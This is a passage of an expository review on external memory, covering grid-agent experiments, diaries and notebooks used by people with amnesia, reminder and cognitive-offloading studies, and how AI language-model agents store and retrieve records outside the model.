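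*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* measures memory by the number of adjustable weights an agent uses to estimate the value of each move. It defines an agent as externalising memory if, with an artifact in view, the agent does at least as well as a larger agent without one. Martin (2026), in slides for a talk of the same title, adds that any agent of the same size or smaller must do worse without the artifact. The table shows how many times the simpler of the paper's two kinds of agent reached the goal, averaged over 30 runs.

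| What the agent could see | 16 weights | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No path | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Slightly longer path | 553 | 2,655 | 8,896 | 8,874 | 9,258 |
| Misleading path | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 | 9,553 |
| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| Landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
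| Its own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

An agent with 16 weights and a visible shortest path reached the goal more than three times as often as an agent with 64 weights and no visible path. Agents that used neural networks gained less. The largest two-layer network improved only from 4,355 to 4,442.

The number of weights is an imperfect measure of memory. In the simpler agents, it also determined how much they could see. An agent with 16 weights, for example, saw only a 4-by-4-pixel patch. These agents also kept no record of their earlier steps. Their weights stored which moves they had learned to make, which is closer to a skill than to remembering a past event.

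Martin argues that reaching a given goal takes a fixed amount of capacity, so if a smaller agent can reach it, the environment must have supplied the rest. But the path may have made the task easier instead. A "first exit" road sign would raise the absent-minded driver's payoff to 4, as his sticker did, without recording anything about his trip. The fixed paths seem more like road signs, because the experimenters drew them before the agent moved.

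Martin and colleagues reply that their agents weren't merely following paths, since random paths and landmarks also helped. This is good evidence that the agents used what they saw in more complicated ways, but it doesn't show that the drawings are memories, because any drawing can make nearby cells easier to tell apart. Agents with 576 weights did as well with the misleading path as with the shortest one.

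They also borrow from philosophers the requirement that a memory be open to change, which rules out fixed paths. They suggest that this requirement may need refining, because fixed paths had the same effect on performance as memory. But this could equally show that an effect on performance is not enough to identify memory.

Their last experiment is a better test, because the agent left the trail itself. Each move drew a noisy line that gradually faded. Slime moulds similarly leave slime trails that they later use to find their way, and some philosophers regard these as external memory. The grid agents got no reward for leaving or following a trail, but agents of every size did somewhat better on average when they could see their trail.

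The evidence that the trail replaced internal memory is weaker. A 256-weight agent with a trail did reliably better than a 400-weight agent without one, which meets the test. But the 400-weight agent did unusually badly, worse even than the 256-weight agent without a trail. A 576-weight agent without a trail did slightly better than the 256-weight agent with one. Martin says in the slides that the trail meets the definition only approximately, in a few cases.

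The trail made little difference to the smallest agents. They reached the goal 250 times with their own trail and 6,467 times with the experimenters' path. The trail marked only where an agent had already been, while the path led to a goal it had not yet found.

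## Diaries and notebooks as aids to recall

The absent-minded driver could rely on a sticker because he always looked at his dashboard and knew what the sticker meant. Someone who keeps a diary has to remember that she keeps one, find the right page and believe what she reads there. People with severe memory loss can fail at any of these steps, though a few have organised their lives around external records.

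### What a diary can return

A diary most easily helps its writer recall facts, such as where she went on Tuesday and whom she met. If she dates her entries, it also helps her recall the order of events. *Developing a Protocol Using Wearable Cameras for Memory Training with Older Adults* (2025) gives the example of an older person who remembers taking her medicine today when she took it yesterday. Healthy ageing impairs memory for the details of single events more than general knowledge of one's own life, so she may know that she takes a pill every morning but not which morning she is remembering. If she ticks off each pill next to the date, she can check whether she has taken today's.

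A diary can also remind its writer of the reasons for a choice, if the writer recorded them. Suppose someone turns down a job in March and by October believes that she never liked the firm. Her March entry may show that she liked it but couldn't face the commute.

A diary may not bring back the experience of remembering. Psychologists distinguish episodic memory, in which a person relives an event from her past, from semantic memory, which is knowledge of facts, including facts about herself. Reading "lunch with Ana, heavy rain" may bring back the café and the conversation. If the reader has no episodic memory of that day, she learns only that she had lunch with Ana and that it rained heavily. K.C. knew his own past only as facts, and Rathbone (2009) notes that he could not recall a specific instance of any of them.

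The Independent's *Amnesia* describes a man who lost much of his memory of his past in an accident. When he first saw the photographs on his living-room wall after the accident, he despaired because he couldn't name the mountains in them or remember climbing them. He spent weeks comparing the routes marked on his maps with his diary entries and photo albums, and talked for hours with his brother about their walking holidays. This let him work out where he had been, but he still couldn't remember being there.

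Keeping a record of one's past can be worth the effort. In *Comprehensive Program of External Cuing to Enhance Procedural Memory*, Kime, Lamb and Wilson describe treating a young woman with dense amnesia who put together an album of labelled photographs of things she had done since her injury. Almost two years after leaving the programme, she was still adding to the album. When asked why, she said "it gives me a time-frame".

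### Where an entry can fail

Using an external aid requires memory, so the people who most need one tend to have the most trouble using it. Many people with brain injuries forget to record things and forget to look at what they recorded. Some keep notes that are too disorganized to use.

Even a careful diarist can record only what she noticed and still remembers. *Cognitive Intervention Targeting Autobiographical Memory Impairment in Patients With Schizophrenia* raises this problem for a treatment in which people with schizophrenia write down recent events every day and share them with a group. These patients' memories tend to be too general, so their entries may lack details that would help them recall an event. The entries may also be false, and the experimenter can't check them from the diary alone, so a patient could end up rehearsing something that never happened.

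People who keep notes must also be able to find them again. John Mills's memory lasts no more than five minutes because his brain once went without oxygen. In The Independent's *Amnesia the reality*, his wife Jackie explains why notes didn't help him: "Writing things down doesn't work if you don't remember that you have a notebook."

People who record enough have trouble finding things even if they have good memories. *Lifelog Retrieval From Daily Digital Data*, a 2022 review of research on continuous personal recording, identifies the volume of data as the main challenge for devices that take pictures all day. Software can now search a photo collection by place, person or content, but the user still has to know roughly what she is looking for.

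Someone whose memory lasts a few minutes needs short entries, because she might forget the beginning of a long one before she reaches the end. But short entries are harder to interpret, as Leonard Shelby found. Although the photographs on the climber's wall were clear, they had no names or dates, so he needed maps, a diary and a brother's help to make sense of them. Labelling them at the time would have saved him much of this work.

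### J.C. and A.V.

J.C. was 20 when an aneurysm ruptured on an artery supplying the back of his brain. When he entered rehabilitation, he reportedly could not remember anything from one minute to the next. Over the following ten years he built and kept refining a system of notebooks, recordings and alarms that compensated for many of his problems. *Coping with amnesia* (Wilson, J.C. and Hughes, 1997), which he co-wrote, describes this system and draws on notes that he, his aunt and his clinical psychologist kept throughout those years.

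The three kinds of aid suit different steps. A person can speak into a recorder while an event is still fresh, without stopping to find a pen. A notebook is easier to search than a tape. An alarm sounds whether or not the person remembers having a notebook, which answers Jackie Mills's objection. These aids would not help someone who could not learn to respond to the alarm or open the notebook, but J.C. evidently could learn to do both. His ten years of refinements suggest that such a system takes a long time to build and that a therapist can't hand it over complete.

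The more recent case of a patient known as A.V. shows in more detail what resources such a person may have. A.V. was also 20 when he fell ill with herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral brain infection that destroyed most of the tissue around the hippocampus on both sides. Researchers tested him eight to ten years later, keeping his smartphone and his mother out of the room because either might have given him cues.

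Without diaries or notebooks, A.V. could recall nothing from several tests after 20 to 30 minutes. He recalled six words from a list of 16 after hearing it once, and five after hearing it for the fifth time. But his IQ was 115, and he scored in the 99th percentile on the visual and abstract reasoning part of the test. He could hold information briefly in mind, and his memory of life before the illness was relatively good.

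A.V. lives independently and has a job. For 100 days in 2019, the researchers logged how he used his phone. The pattern was consistent with him using it for tasks that the damaged part of his brain would normally do. He had an advantage because he had excelled in computer science at school and had planned a career in information technology. An older patient might have had to learn the technical skills after the injury.

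The phone may not fully explain A.V.'s success. No one compared his life with and without it, and the researchers also credit his mother's consistent and insightful care. J.C. had an aunt and a psychologist who followed his progress for a decade. Both cases were published partly because they went unusually well, so they show what a person with severe amnesia can achieve but are little guide to what is typical. In *A Practical Framework for Understanding Compensatory Behaviour*, Wilson (1996) used a long-term follow-up of people with memory impairments to look for predictors of success, and found that age, the severity of the memory loss, and any further cognitive problems all mattered. J.C. and A.V. were both young, and A.V. had few problems apart from his memory.

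### Clive Wearing's diary

Clive Wearing, an English musician, also lost his memory to encephalitis and wrote constantly. Sacks (2007) explains that Wearing had no evidence of ever having been awake before, so he always felt he had just regained consciousness. The journal he began, at first on scraps of paper, consisted mostly of announcements that he was awake. One afternoon he wrote that he was "properly" awake at 2:10, "finally" awake at 2:14, and "completely" awake at 2:35. That evening he wrote that he had woken for the first time at 9:40, "despite my previous claims", and then crossed this out as well.

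In a film published by Macmillan, Deborah Wearing describes how her husband Clive keeps his diary. He writes that at 10:50 he is awake for the first time. Then he notices an entry from 10:48 where he wrote the same thing, and denies that he was awake then, saying "That wasn't me." He goes back through the diary crossing out the old entries, and underlines the new one.

Wearing made entries every few minutes, usually had the diary in front of him, and read it, so he did not have John Mills's problem. He recognised the handwriting as his own, although he did not know how the entries had got there. But whereas Otto accepts whatever his notebook contains, Wearing disbelieved every entry because it conflicted with his vivid impression that he had only just woken up.

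A more informative diary would probably not have solved this. An entry about lunch would also have implied that he was awake at lunchtime, so he would have had the same grounds for rejecting it. The length of his memory cannot be the whole explanation either, because at first J.C. also forgot things from one minute to the next. The difference may be that J.C. came to accept that he had a past he could not remember. Someone who accepts this can treat his own handwriting as good evidence about that past.

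Wearing was still writing such entries in 2007, more than 20 years after he started. They did inform Deborah, who says that his love for her is the strongest thing in his life and that his diaries bear this out.

### Learning to use a notebook

Some people with amnesia can learn from therapists to use a notebook, even though they will not remember the lessons. They can do so because amnesia usually spares procedural memory, which Wu defines as the ability to learn skills and associations from experience without consciously recollecting it. The woman with the photo album had a datebook and a watch that chimed every hour to remind her to look at it. With enough repetition, reaching for the book at the chime can become a habit, as touch typing does. Kime and colleagues caution that such aids work only to the extent that procedural memory is intact.

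*Memory rehabilitation*, a review of the field, describes a training method by Sohlberg and Mateer that they tried with a 19-year-old with severe memory deficits. The notebook had sections for basic facts about where he was and what was going on, daily activities, appointments, transport, names and feelings. Training ran for six months, in three phases:

1. *Acquisition:* the patient learned what each section was for.
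2. *Application:* he learned how to make entries.
3. *Adaptation:* he used the notebook in everyday settings.

The last phase matters because patients may not keep up a habit outside the clinic where they formed it. Franzen and Haut reviewed earlier research on compensating for memory loss and found that very little of what patients learned carried over outside rehabilitation. Godfrey and Knight concluded that patients rarely kept their gains, and Jennett and Lincoln argued that the benefits were minimal for the effort. Wilson was more optimistic, having found that patients used memory aids more after rehabilitation.

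Embarrassment may be one reason people stop using notebooks. When someone relies on a notebook in a meeting, everyone can see that they can't remember. Undark's *Forgotten not gone* describes Angie, a woman with amnesia who managed a group of employees and went to great lengths to seem normal. She succeeded, but found it exhausting and took early retirement.

Bergquist (2020) presents recommendations from a group of brain-injury specialists, which are stronger for people with milder problems. For mild memory impairment after a head injury, training in memory strategies is a "practice standard". This training includes both notebooks and mental techniques such as visual imagery, so the recommendation doesn't show what notebooks add. For severe impairment, the use of external aids is the weaker "practice guideline", which recommends that patients practise with them directly on everyday activities.

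Randomised trials can show whether patients improve because of a notebook or the attention that comes with it. Two such trials tested memory books for people with Alzheimer's disease, along with training for their caregivers. *Methods to Enhance Verbal Communication between Individuals with Alzheimer's Disease*, a systematic review from 2010, rated neither trial as high quality. In Bourgeois's trial, patients said more, and were more informative, in five-minute conversations with their professional caregivers. In Burgio's, the groups did not differ significantly in how coherent their conversations became. Both trials measured conversation, in which a caregiver can turn to the right page and ask about it, so they show little about whether a patient would open the book alone.

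The diary treatment for schizophrenia aimed to strengthen memory rather than replace it. Two studies found that patients' memories became more specific after they wrote down recent events and discussed them, and in one the improvement lasted up to three months. Writing an event down the same week makes a person recall it once more while she still can, and the group discussion makes her recall it again. The studies can't show how much of the benefit comes from the diary and how much from the discussion. The method also took a lot of time and motivation.

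### Photographs compared with a written diary

A camera can record things that a diary misses because the writer did not notice them or forgot them by evening. Berry and colleagues (2007) compared the two methods in one patient with amnesia. She reviewed some events using pictures taken throughout the day by SenseCam, a small wearable camera, and others using a written diary. According to *Lifelog Retrieval From Daily Digital Data*, both helped her recall events in the short term, but only the camera helped in the long term.

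One plausible explanation is that a photograph contains far more potential cues than a sentence. A diary entry about a walk might mention the weather and a companion, while the pictures also show a gate, a dog and a red coat, any of which might prompt another memory. But the evidence comes from a single patient, and the effect may depend on which memories her illness had spared. It is also hard to know whether she was recalling the events or only the pictures. After reviewing the pictures enough times, a patient might describe a walk accurately because she had learned them, as the climber learned his routes from maps. This could be useful to her even if she didn't remember the walk.

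Reviewing a record can also have a side effect. Cinel, Cortis Mack and Ward (2018), in *Towards Augmented Human Memory*, gave participants a tour of a university campus, showing them several objects at each location, each with its own comment. Participants then saw photographs of half the objects from half the locations, and tried to name each object and recall its comment. Later, they tried to recall everything given only the location names.

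The participants recalled more of the objects they had reviewed. But they recalled fewer of the other objects from the same locations than of objects from locations they had not reviewed. Psychologists call this retrieval-induced forgetting, and Cinel and colleagues found it again in a second experiment. By the same mechanism, someone who goes over her photographs of a wedding every evening may find it harder to remember the guests who aren't in them. But the participants reviewed the objects by trying to recall them, and simply rereading a diary might not have this effect.

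### Whether recording weakens memory

People also worry more generally that keeping records makes them put less effort into remembering. Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011) studied a modern version of this, which became known as the "Google effect". In one experiment, participants read trivia statements that were then saved in folders on a computer, and later remembered which folder a statement was in better than what it said. In another, participants faced hard general-knowledge questions and then did a Stroop task, which measures how much a word's meaning distracts people from naming its colour. The results suggested that hard questions made people think of the Internet.

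Attempts to replicate these findings have had mixed results. Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated the Stroop experiment and did not find the effect. Schooler and Storm (2021) did find that people remember saved information less well, but only when they had reason to think it had been saved reliably. The effect therefore looks more like a sensible use of memory than damage to it, since people stop retaining information they trust they can retrieve.

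Recording information may also help people remember other things. Eliseev and Marsh (2021) describe evidence that people remember more of a new list of words if they believe an earlier list is safely stored. If so, recording the first list frees some capacity for the second. A study would have to test both lists to detect both the poorer memory for the first and the better memory for the second.

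Henkel (2014) found that people remembered museum objects less well if they had photographed them than if they had only looked at them. Soares and Storm (2018) found that this impairment persisted even when participants knew they would not have the photographs later, which suggests that they were not simply relying on the camera to keep the details. Taking the picture may instead have distracted them, or made them feel that they had already taken the object in. The impairment disappeared when Henkel had participants zoom in on part of the object, and in experiments by Barasch and colleagues (2017) in which people chose what to photograph. Recording therefore does not always weaken memory, and how closely people attend to what they record seems to matter more.

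All these experiments test people's memory after taking the record away. This is the right test for someone who might lose her phone, but it is misleading about everyday life, when she usually has it. Henkel's participants could have described an object in more detail by looking at their photograph of it than anyone could from memory alone.

The experiments are also too short to show whether years of keeping records weaken a person's ability to remember. They can show only that someone remembers a particular saved fact less well. Schacter (2022) finds no evidence of a general decline, though he regards the question as open, and Gilbert and colleagues argue that people who predict one are extrapolating from short-term results. A.V.'s memory scores stayed the same over three years of heavy phone use, but they were already so low that they had little room to fall, so patients like him can't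 settle the question. Children might be more at risk than adults, because they would be relying on records while their memory was still developing.

There is better evidence that records distort people's judgement of their own memory. In experiments by Ward (2021), people who had looked up answers with a search engine sometimes forgot they had done so and believed they had known the answers themselves. They also overestimated how well they would do on later questions without the search engine. Someone who makes this mistake about her diary may leave it at home when she needs it.

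## Reminders as aids to carrying out plans

A diary can preserve a decision without bringing it to mind at the right moment. A woman who plans to post a form on Thursday, for example, has to remember it while she is busy with something else, and in time to catch the post. Once she has posted it, the intention should no longer come to mind, or she may spend Friday morning looking for a form she has already sent.

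Psychologists usually study this with a task that keeps people busy. In one version that Gilbert and colleagues describe, participants sort strings of letters into words and non-words, and try to remember to press a third button if a particular word appears. The experimenter does not prompt them during the sorting, and if they forget, they sort the word like any other.

### Times, events and keeping watch

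The cue for an intention can be an event, such as the arrival of a signature, or a time, such as 5 p.m. An event can bring an intention to mind without effort, which psychologists call spontaneous retrieval. Gilbert (2014), in *Strategic offloading of delayed intentions into the external environment*, gives the example of someone who sees a mailbox and remembers that she has a letter to post. She could instead monitor for the cue by continually looking for a mailbox as she walks down the street. Theories of prospective memory generally hold that people shift between spontaneous retrieval and monitoring.

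Monitoring is safer if the mailbox is easy to miss, but it takes attention away from everything else. *Let it go* (Dupre and Ball, 2026) cites studies in which people worked more slowly on their current task while they held an intention ready, even when they could not yet act on it.

Times are harder to notice than mailboxes, since an office looks much the same at 5 p.m. as it did at 4:50. An office worker can keep checking the clock or set an alarm, which turns the time into an event she can notice. Phones can do something similar with places by sounding an alert when their owner comes near the post office.

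### A poor note and a good one

Suppose that on Monday she writes this on a pad and puts the pad in a drawer:

> Form – Thursday!

She could instead set an alert on her phone for 12:30 on Thursday, with this text:

> On the way to lunch, if Maria has signed page 4, post the grant form (blue folder, top of desk). It must arrive by Friday. If she hasn't signed, ring her and arrange to deliver it by hand. Mark this as done only when the form is in the postbox.

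A usable reminder needs an action, a cue, any condition that applies, and a way to show whether the task is done. The note on the pad describes the action vaguely and has no working cue while the pad is in a drawer. The alert sounds when she is about to walk past a postbox, so she can act at once. If it sounded at 9 a.m. during a meeting, she would still have to remember the form herself until lunch.

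Its wording also mentions both when to act and what to do. Gilbert and colleagues cite a study suggesting that reminding people of the cue may help more than reminding them of the action. This makes sense if people mostly know what they meant to do but fail to notice when to do it.

She can turn to page 4 to check whether Maria has signed, rather than rely on memory. The text also covers what to do if Maria hasn't. Without that instruction, she might dismiss the alert and decide to deal with the form later, with no reminder to do so.

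People often silence an alert as soon as it sounds, meaning to act in a minute. If the phone rings in that minute, they may forget the task, with no further alert to remind them. The alert should therefore repeat until they mark the task as done. An unneeded repeat does little harm if they can quickly check that the task is done, for example by seeing that the folder for unsent forms is empty.

### When people choose to set a reminder

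Writing the longer note takes about as long as posting the form. Nobody could write one for every small intention, so people have to decide which intentions to leave to memory.

Gilbert studied this choice with a task in which participants drag numbered circles in order, taking one or three special circles to a different side from the rest. Participants could leave themselves a reminder by dragging a special circle next to its side at the start, where it stayed until they reached its number. Gilbert told 100 online participants that they could do this if they wished.

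Participants set more reminders when they had three special circles than when they had one, and more when an arithmetic question interrupted them. Most participants set reminders either nearly always or hardly ever. Interruptions reduce accuracy when people rely on memory alone, but they did not reduce it in this experiment, so participants seem to have used reminders to compensate for the interruptions.

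The delays in this task last only about 10 seconds, so Gilbert also tested whether performance on it was related to remembering plans over several days, as when someone has to post a form on Thursday. He offered people small bonuses for visiting a web page two, five and seven days later. Those who did better on the circle task collected slightly more bonuses. The link was weak, but stronger than for the more traditional memory tests he tried. The circle task leaves out the everyday risk of repeating an action by mistake, such as taking the same pill twice, because each circle disappears once a participant has dealt with it.

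In a harder version, reminders cost points. Participants earn 10 points for each special circle they get right from memory, but fewer if they choose to use reminders, and the number on offer changes from round to round. Gilbert and colleagues report that people in one such experiment forgot about 45% of the special circles when relying on memory and about 5% with reminders. The offer at which someone would do equally well either way is

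$$\text{break-even offer} = 10 \times \frac{\text{accuracy from memory}}{\text{accuracy with reminders}}$$

For someone who is 55% accurate from memory and 95% accurate with reminders, this comes to 5.8 points, so she should accept reminders at 6 points and refuse them at 5.

Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, gave 164 people a version of this task. Everyone first did five practice rounds from memory. As training, half of them predicted their score before each round and saw their actual score after it. The other half made no predictions and saw no scores.

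| | No training | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy expected from memory | 47% | 59% |
| Actual accuracy from memory | 65% | 70% |
| Accuracy with reminders | 97% | 97% |
| Break-even offer (points) | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| Offer at which they switched to reminders (points) | 5.1 | 6.3 |

Both groups accepted reminders at offers where they would have earned more from memory, though the loss was small. At an offer of 6 points, someone with the untrained group's average accuracy would earn 6.5 points per circle from memory and 5.8 with reminders. Outside the laboratory, an alert takes a few seconds to set, and forgetting the form could lose her the grant. These results therefore don't show that people set too many reminders in everyday life.

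### Confidence and effort

The untrained group expected to remember 47% of the circles. If they had been right, their break-even offer would have been about 4.9 points, close to the 5.1 at which they switched. So on average, their choices were sensible given how well they expected to remember.

Confidence also seemed to affect reminder use in earlier experiments. In one that Gilbert and colleagues review, people with less confidence in their memory set more reminders, although their confidence was unrelated to how well they remembered. In another, the researchers described the same level of performance to some participants as "excellent work" and to others as leaving "room for improvement". Participants whose confidence rose relied less on reminders, though their memory was no better.

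Confidence is only part of the explanation. One group in the second experiment had easy practice rounds as well as praise, and became overconfident. Overconfidence should have led them to use too few reminders, but they still used slightly too many. People may be willing to give up a few points to avoid the effort of remembering. This fits the finding that participants relied less heavily on reminders when the researchers paid them according to their performance. Habit also matters, as people who had to use one method tended to stay with it once they could choose.

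If wrong beliefs about memory lead to poor choices, correcting those beliefs should help. The training seemed to help in Ngai and Gilbert's first experiment, where it halved the gap between the break-even offer and the offer at which people switched. Their second experiment, with 416 people, did not replicate that result. The fully trained group relied on reminders too much by 1.1 points on average, compared with 0.8 for the untrained group.

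Ngai and Gilbert point out that the average can hide improvement, because training might make an underconfident person set fewer reminders and an overconfident person set more. They therefore measured how far each person was from her own break-even offer in either direction, and the distance was 2.4 points without training and 2.0 with it. They call the evidence for the training strong, which seems too generous because the improvement was small and they had not registered this analysis in advance. Seeing one's scores seemed to matter more than making predictions, which did not reliably improve choices on its own.

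Overconfidence is probably the more harmful mistake, because someone who trusts her memory too much won't set a reminder. In one experiment that Gilbert and colleagues review, people aged 65 to 84 overestimated how well they would do from memory. Even when they could set reminders, they did worse than people aged 18 to 30.

### When an expected reminder doesn't come

People are more likely to set reminders for intentions that matter to them. Gilbert and colleagues observe that, as a result, a person whose phone fails remembers mainly the unimportant ones.

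Dupre and Ball tested what happens when a trusted reminder goes missing. In two sessions, 320 students sorted words from non-words while keeping in mind four intentions of the form "when DUNE appears, press the space bar and type MANOR". In the first part of each session, none of these special words appeared, and the researchers stopped the students four times to ask what they had been thinking about. In the second part, the words appeared, and students with reminders had the word pairs at the top of the screen.

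In the first session, every student who had been promised reminders got them. Before the second, the researchers told some students that they would definitely get reminders and others that they had a 50% chance of getting them. In fact, half of each group saw none. A third group never had any reminders. The table gives the results of the second session.

| What students expected | Share of thoughts about the intentions | Correct, reminders shown | Correct, no reminders |
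|---|---|---|---|
| Certain reminders | 13–16% | 76% | 15% |
| 50% chance | 30–32% | 75% | 21% |
| No reminders | 36–45% | – | 24–29% |

Students who were certain of reminders thought much less about their intentions and more about the sorting. They seem to have learned to do this from experience, because in the first session students with reminders had thought about their intentions roughly as often as those without. People who set reminders may still keep in mind that they have something to do. In an earlier brain-imaging study, activity associated with the content of an intention changed when participants set reminders, but activity associated with remembering that *something* needed doing did not fall.

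When the reminders failed to appear, students who had counted on them got 15% right, compared with 29% for the matching group that had never expected them. Dupre and Ball call this difference suggestive rather than definitive because the statistical evidence for it was weak. There was much stronger evidence that the students who expected reminders had stopped thinking about their intentions.

Even so, trusting the reminders was worthwhile. By a rough calculation from these averages, students who fully trusted them would do better than students with none as long as the reminders appeared more than about 23% of the time. Like the absent-minded driver with his sticker, the students had so little success without help that even unreliable help was useful. This is less reassuring when someone has a task she must not miss. She might set a second alert on another device, or keep thinking about the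 task and accept being a little distracted.

As with saved facts, the loss seems to be limited to what people offloaded. Gilbert and colleagues cite an experiment in which using reminders did not affect how well people later remembered new intentions without reminders, at least in the short term. Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, found a similar trade-off for particular information in a pattern-copying task. When the researchers made offloading harder, participants did less of it and copied less well, but remembered the patterns better in a surprise test.

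### A pager for people with brain injuries

Most of these participants had ordinary memories and lost only points when they forgot. People with brain injuries may forget to eat, wash or take their medicine. J.C. spent years building his own system of alarms and notebooks, but many people with memory problems could not set up or maintain one.

NeuroPage sends reminders to a pager that the user wears on a belt or carries in a pocket. An engineer in California whose son had a head injury developed it with a neuropsychologist (Wilson, Evans and colleagues, 1997, *Evaluation of NeuroPage*). Staff enter each person's reminders into a schedule, and the pager receives messages such as "take your tablets" at the right time. The user has to notice the pager and read the message, but does not have to program the pager or remember to check it.

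After a pilot study with 15 people, the researchers ran a randomised trial with 143 people aged 8 to 83. All had problems with memory, planning, attention or organisation, most after a head injury or a stroke. The participants chose everyday tasks to be reminded of, such as taking medicine or keeping appointments, and the researchers measured how many of these tasks each participant carried out.

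The trial had a crossover design. After two weeks without the pager, one group used it for seven weeks while the other waited, and then the groups swapped for another seven weeks. More than 80% of those who completed the trial did significantly better with the pager than they had at the start.

*A randomised control trial to evaluate a paging system* (Wilson, Emslie and colleagues, 2005) gives separate figures for the 63 participants with traumatic brain injury. The table shows the share of tasks they carried out in the first and last two weeks of each seven-week period.

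| | Start | End of first period | End of second period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pager first | 47% | 72% (with pager) | 67% (pager returned) |
| Waiting first | 48% | 49% (waiting) | 74% (with pager) |

The waiting group hardly changed until it got the pager, so the improvement was not simply recovery over time. A waiting-list comparison can't rule out that some of the improvement came from the attention and encouragement participants received along with the pager. With the pager, participants still missed more than a quarter of their tasks. The percentages don't show whether they missed the message or read it and did not act.

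Seven weeks after returning the pager, the first group had kept about four-fifths of its improvement. By contrast, in Dupre and Ball's study, students who lost their reminders may have done worse than students who never had any. Those students had only just learned their word pairs and did not know that they would have to manage without reminders. The pager users knew that the pager had gone, and they had already had seven weeks of practice. Someone who takes her tablets at 8 a.m. every day for seven weeks may come to take them out of habit when she clears away breakfast. A single appointment offers no chance to form a habit, so the pager's lasting benefit may be mostly for routine tasks.

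Fish, Manly and colleagues (2006), in *Further investigation into the NeuroPage system for memory and planning disorders*, found that people who had had a stroke also improved with the pager, but after giving it back they lost more of the improvement than people with traumatic brain injury did. Some people may therefore need to keep such a device permanently.

### If-then plans

Someone can also attach an action to a daily event without a pager, by deciding in advance exactly when she will do it. "When I put on my coat for lunch on Thursday, I'll pick up the blue folder" is an if-then plan, which psychologists also call an implementation intention. Like the good note, it contains a cue and an action, but she keeps both in her head. Seeing the coat should remind her of the folder, so that she needn't watch the clock all morning.

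An if-then plan takes a moment to make, and she can't leave it at home. But she has to remember it until Thursday and notice the cue when it comes. The cue may never come if a colleague brings her a sandwich and she doesn't need to put on her coat. The plan also leaves no record of whether she has posted the form. A person with amnesia as severe as K.C.'s would probably forget the plan before the cue arrived.

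The laboratory tasks suggest roughly how much a reminder can add to an instruction that already has this form. "When DUNE appears, press the space bar and type MANOR" specifies both the cue and the action, yet students relying on memory did this less than a third of the time, compared with about three-quarters with reminders on the screen. The comparison is unfavorable to if-then plans because the word pairs were arbitrary, the students had four to learn, and nobody had taught them to rehearse the link between the cue and the action. A coat is easier to connect with a folder that she needs to take outside.

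She can also combine the two methods. If she plans to open her diary whenever she sits down with her morning coffee, she has to remember only that plan and can leave the rest of the week's intentions written there.

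## How AI systems write and read external memory

A person who opens her diary with her morning coffee returns to it by habit, but a language model begins each call with no trace of the one before unless the software around it supplies one. Developers have therefore built external records into AI agents. Because developers can log everything an agent writes and reads, they can often see which step failed, which is much harder with a person and her notebook.

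### Why a model starts each call afresh

A large language model computes its output from its weights, which are numbers set during training, and its context window, which is the limited number of tokens (words or parts of words) it can process in one call. Answering a question doesn't change the weights, so if a user mentions her job title and asks for it a minute later, the model can answer only because the software sends her first message again with the second.

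*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai et al., 2026) describes each new session as beginning with "partial amnesia". The model keeps what it learned in training, much as K.C. kept his factual knowledge, but has nothing from last week's conversation. Developers could try to add a new fact to the weights, but this takes retraining or special editing, which can damage other abilities. The same weights also serve millions of users, so they are poorly suited to storing facts about one person, such as a job title.

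A larger context window only postpones the problem. Khan and Lipizzi (2026) point out in *Memory in the Loop* that the model must reprocess the whole window at every step, and that an agent that runs long enough will outgrow any window. Models also tend to miss facts in the middle of a long text. Anthropic's engineers report in *Effective context engineering for AI agents* that recall becomes less accurate as the window fills. They attribute this partly to the number of relationships between pairs of tokens, which grows with the square of the text's length. Doubling a text from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens increases the number of pairs from about one million to about four million.

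### One fact through the memory cycle

A memory store is a set of files or a database outside the model. The harness is the software that runs the model repeatedly, gives it tools and controls what enters its context window. An example from Hugging Face's *mem-agent* (2025) shows how the two work together.

The store in this example is a folder of text files. The main file lists a user's name, birthplace and other details, and links to a file about his employer. The user wants to enter a raffle for a flat and asks the model for the exact job title in his contract. The model opens the main file, then the employer's file, finds no title in either and asks him for it. He replies that he is an "AI Researcher" and asks the model to add the title to its records. The model writes a short piece of code, and the harness runs it, which adds a line with the title to the main file.

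The published example stops there. The last four rows of the table add a hypothetical continuation in which he asks for the title again in a later session and is then promoted.

| Step | What happens to the job title | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Choose | He asks the model to save it | Here the user, though often the model |
| Write | A new line goes into the main file | The model writes the edit and the harness carries it out |
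| Index | The line sits with his other personal details | The designers set the format and the model picks the file |
| Retrieve | The model opens the main file | The model, though in many systems the harness searches automatically |
| Place in the context window | The file's text comes back to the model | The harness |
| Use | The model gives him the title | The model |
| Revise or delete | The new title replaces the old one | The model, or the user, who can edit the file himself |

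Indexing means arranging records so a later search can find them. Here the folders and links do this. Many other stores use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. A search can then match "What do I do for a living?" with a line about a job title, even though they share no important words.

When the model does the searching, it needs some cue that a relevant record exists. John Mills had the same difficulty with notebooks. A harness that searches automatically avoids this problem, but it may fill the context window with irrelevant records.

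The new line also omits whether anyone checked the title the user wanted in his contract. The file records what he said the title was, so a later session can't tell whether it was ever confirmed.

### From one long prompt to managed stores

Zhou and colleagues, following an earlier classification by Du, describe four designs for memory. The simplest keeps the whole history, or a summary of it, in the context window, and loses it when the session ends. A second design keeps recent text in the window and searches an outside store for the rest. It can hold far more, but if the search misses a record, the agent behaves as if it had never stored it. Hierarchical systems add rules for which records to promote, merge or forget. Adaptive systems adjust such rules from experience.

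Packer and colleagues introduced MemGPT, an early hierarchical memory system, in 2023. Its design is based on operating systems, which move data between a small, fast memory and a large, slow disk. MemGPT keeps the information needed for the current task in the context window and stores the rest outside it, and the model uses tools to move information between the two.

Generative Agents, by Park and colleagues (2023), simulated the inhabitants of a small town. Each character had a store of observations in plain sentences, and the harness ranked them whenever the character had to act:

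$$\text{score} = \text{recency} + \text{importance} + \text{relevance}$$

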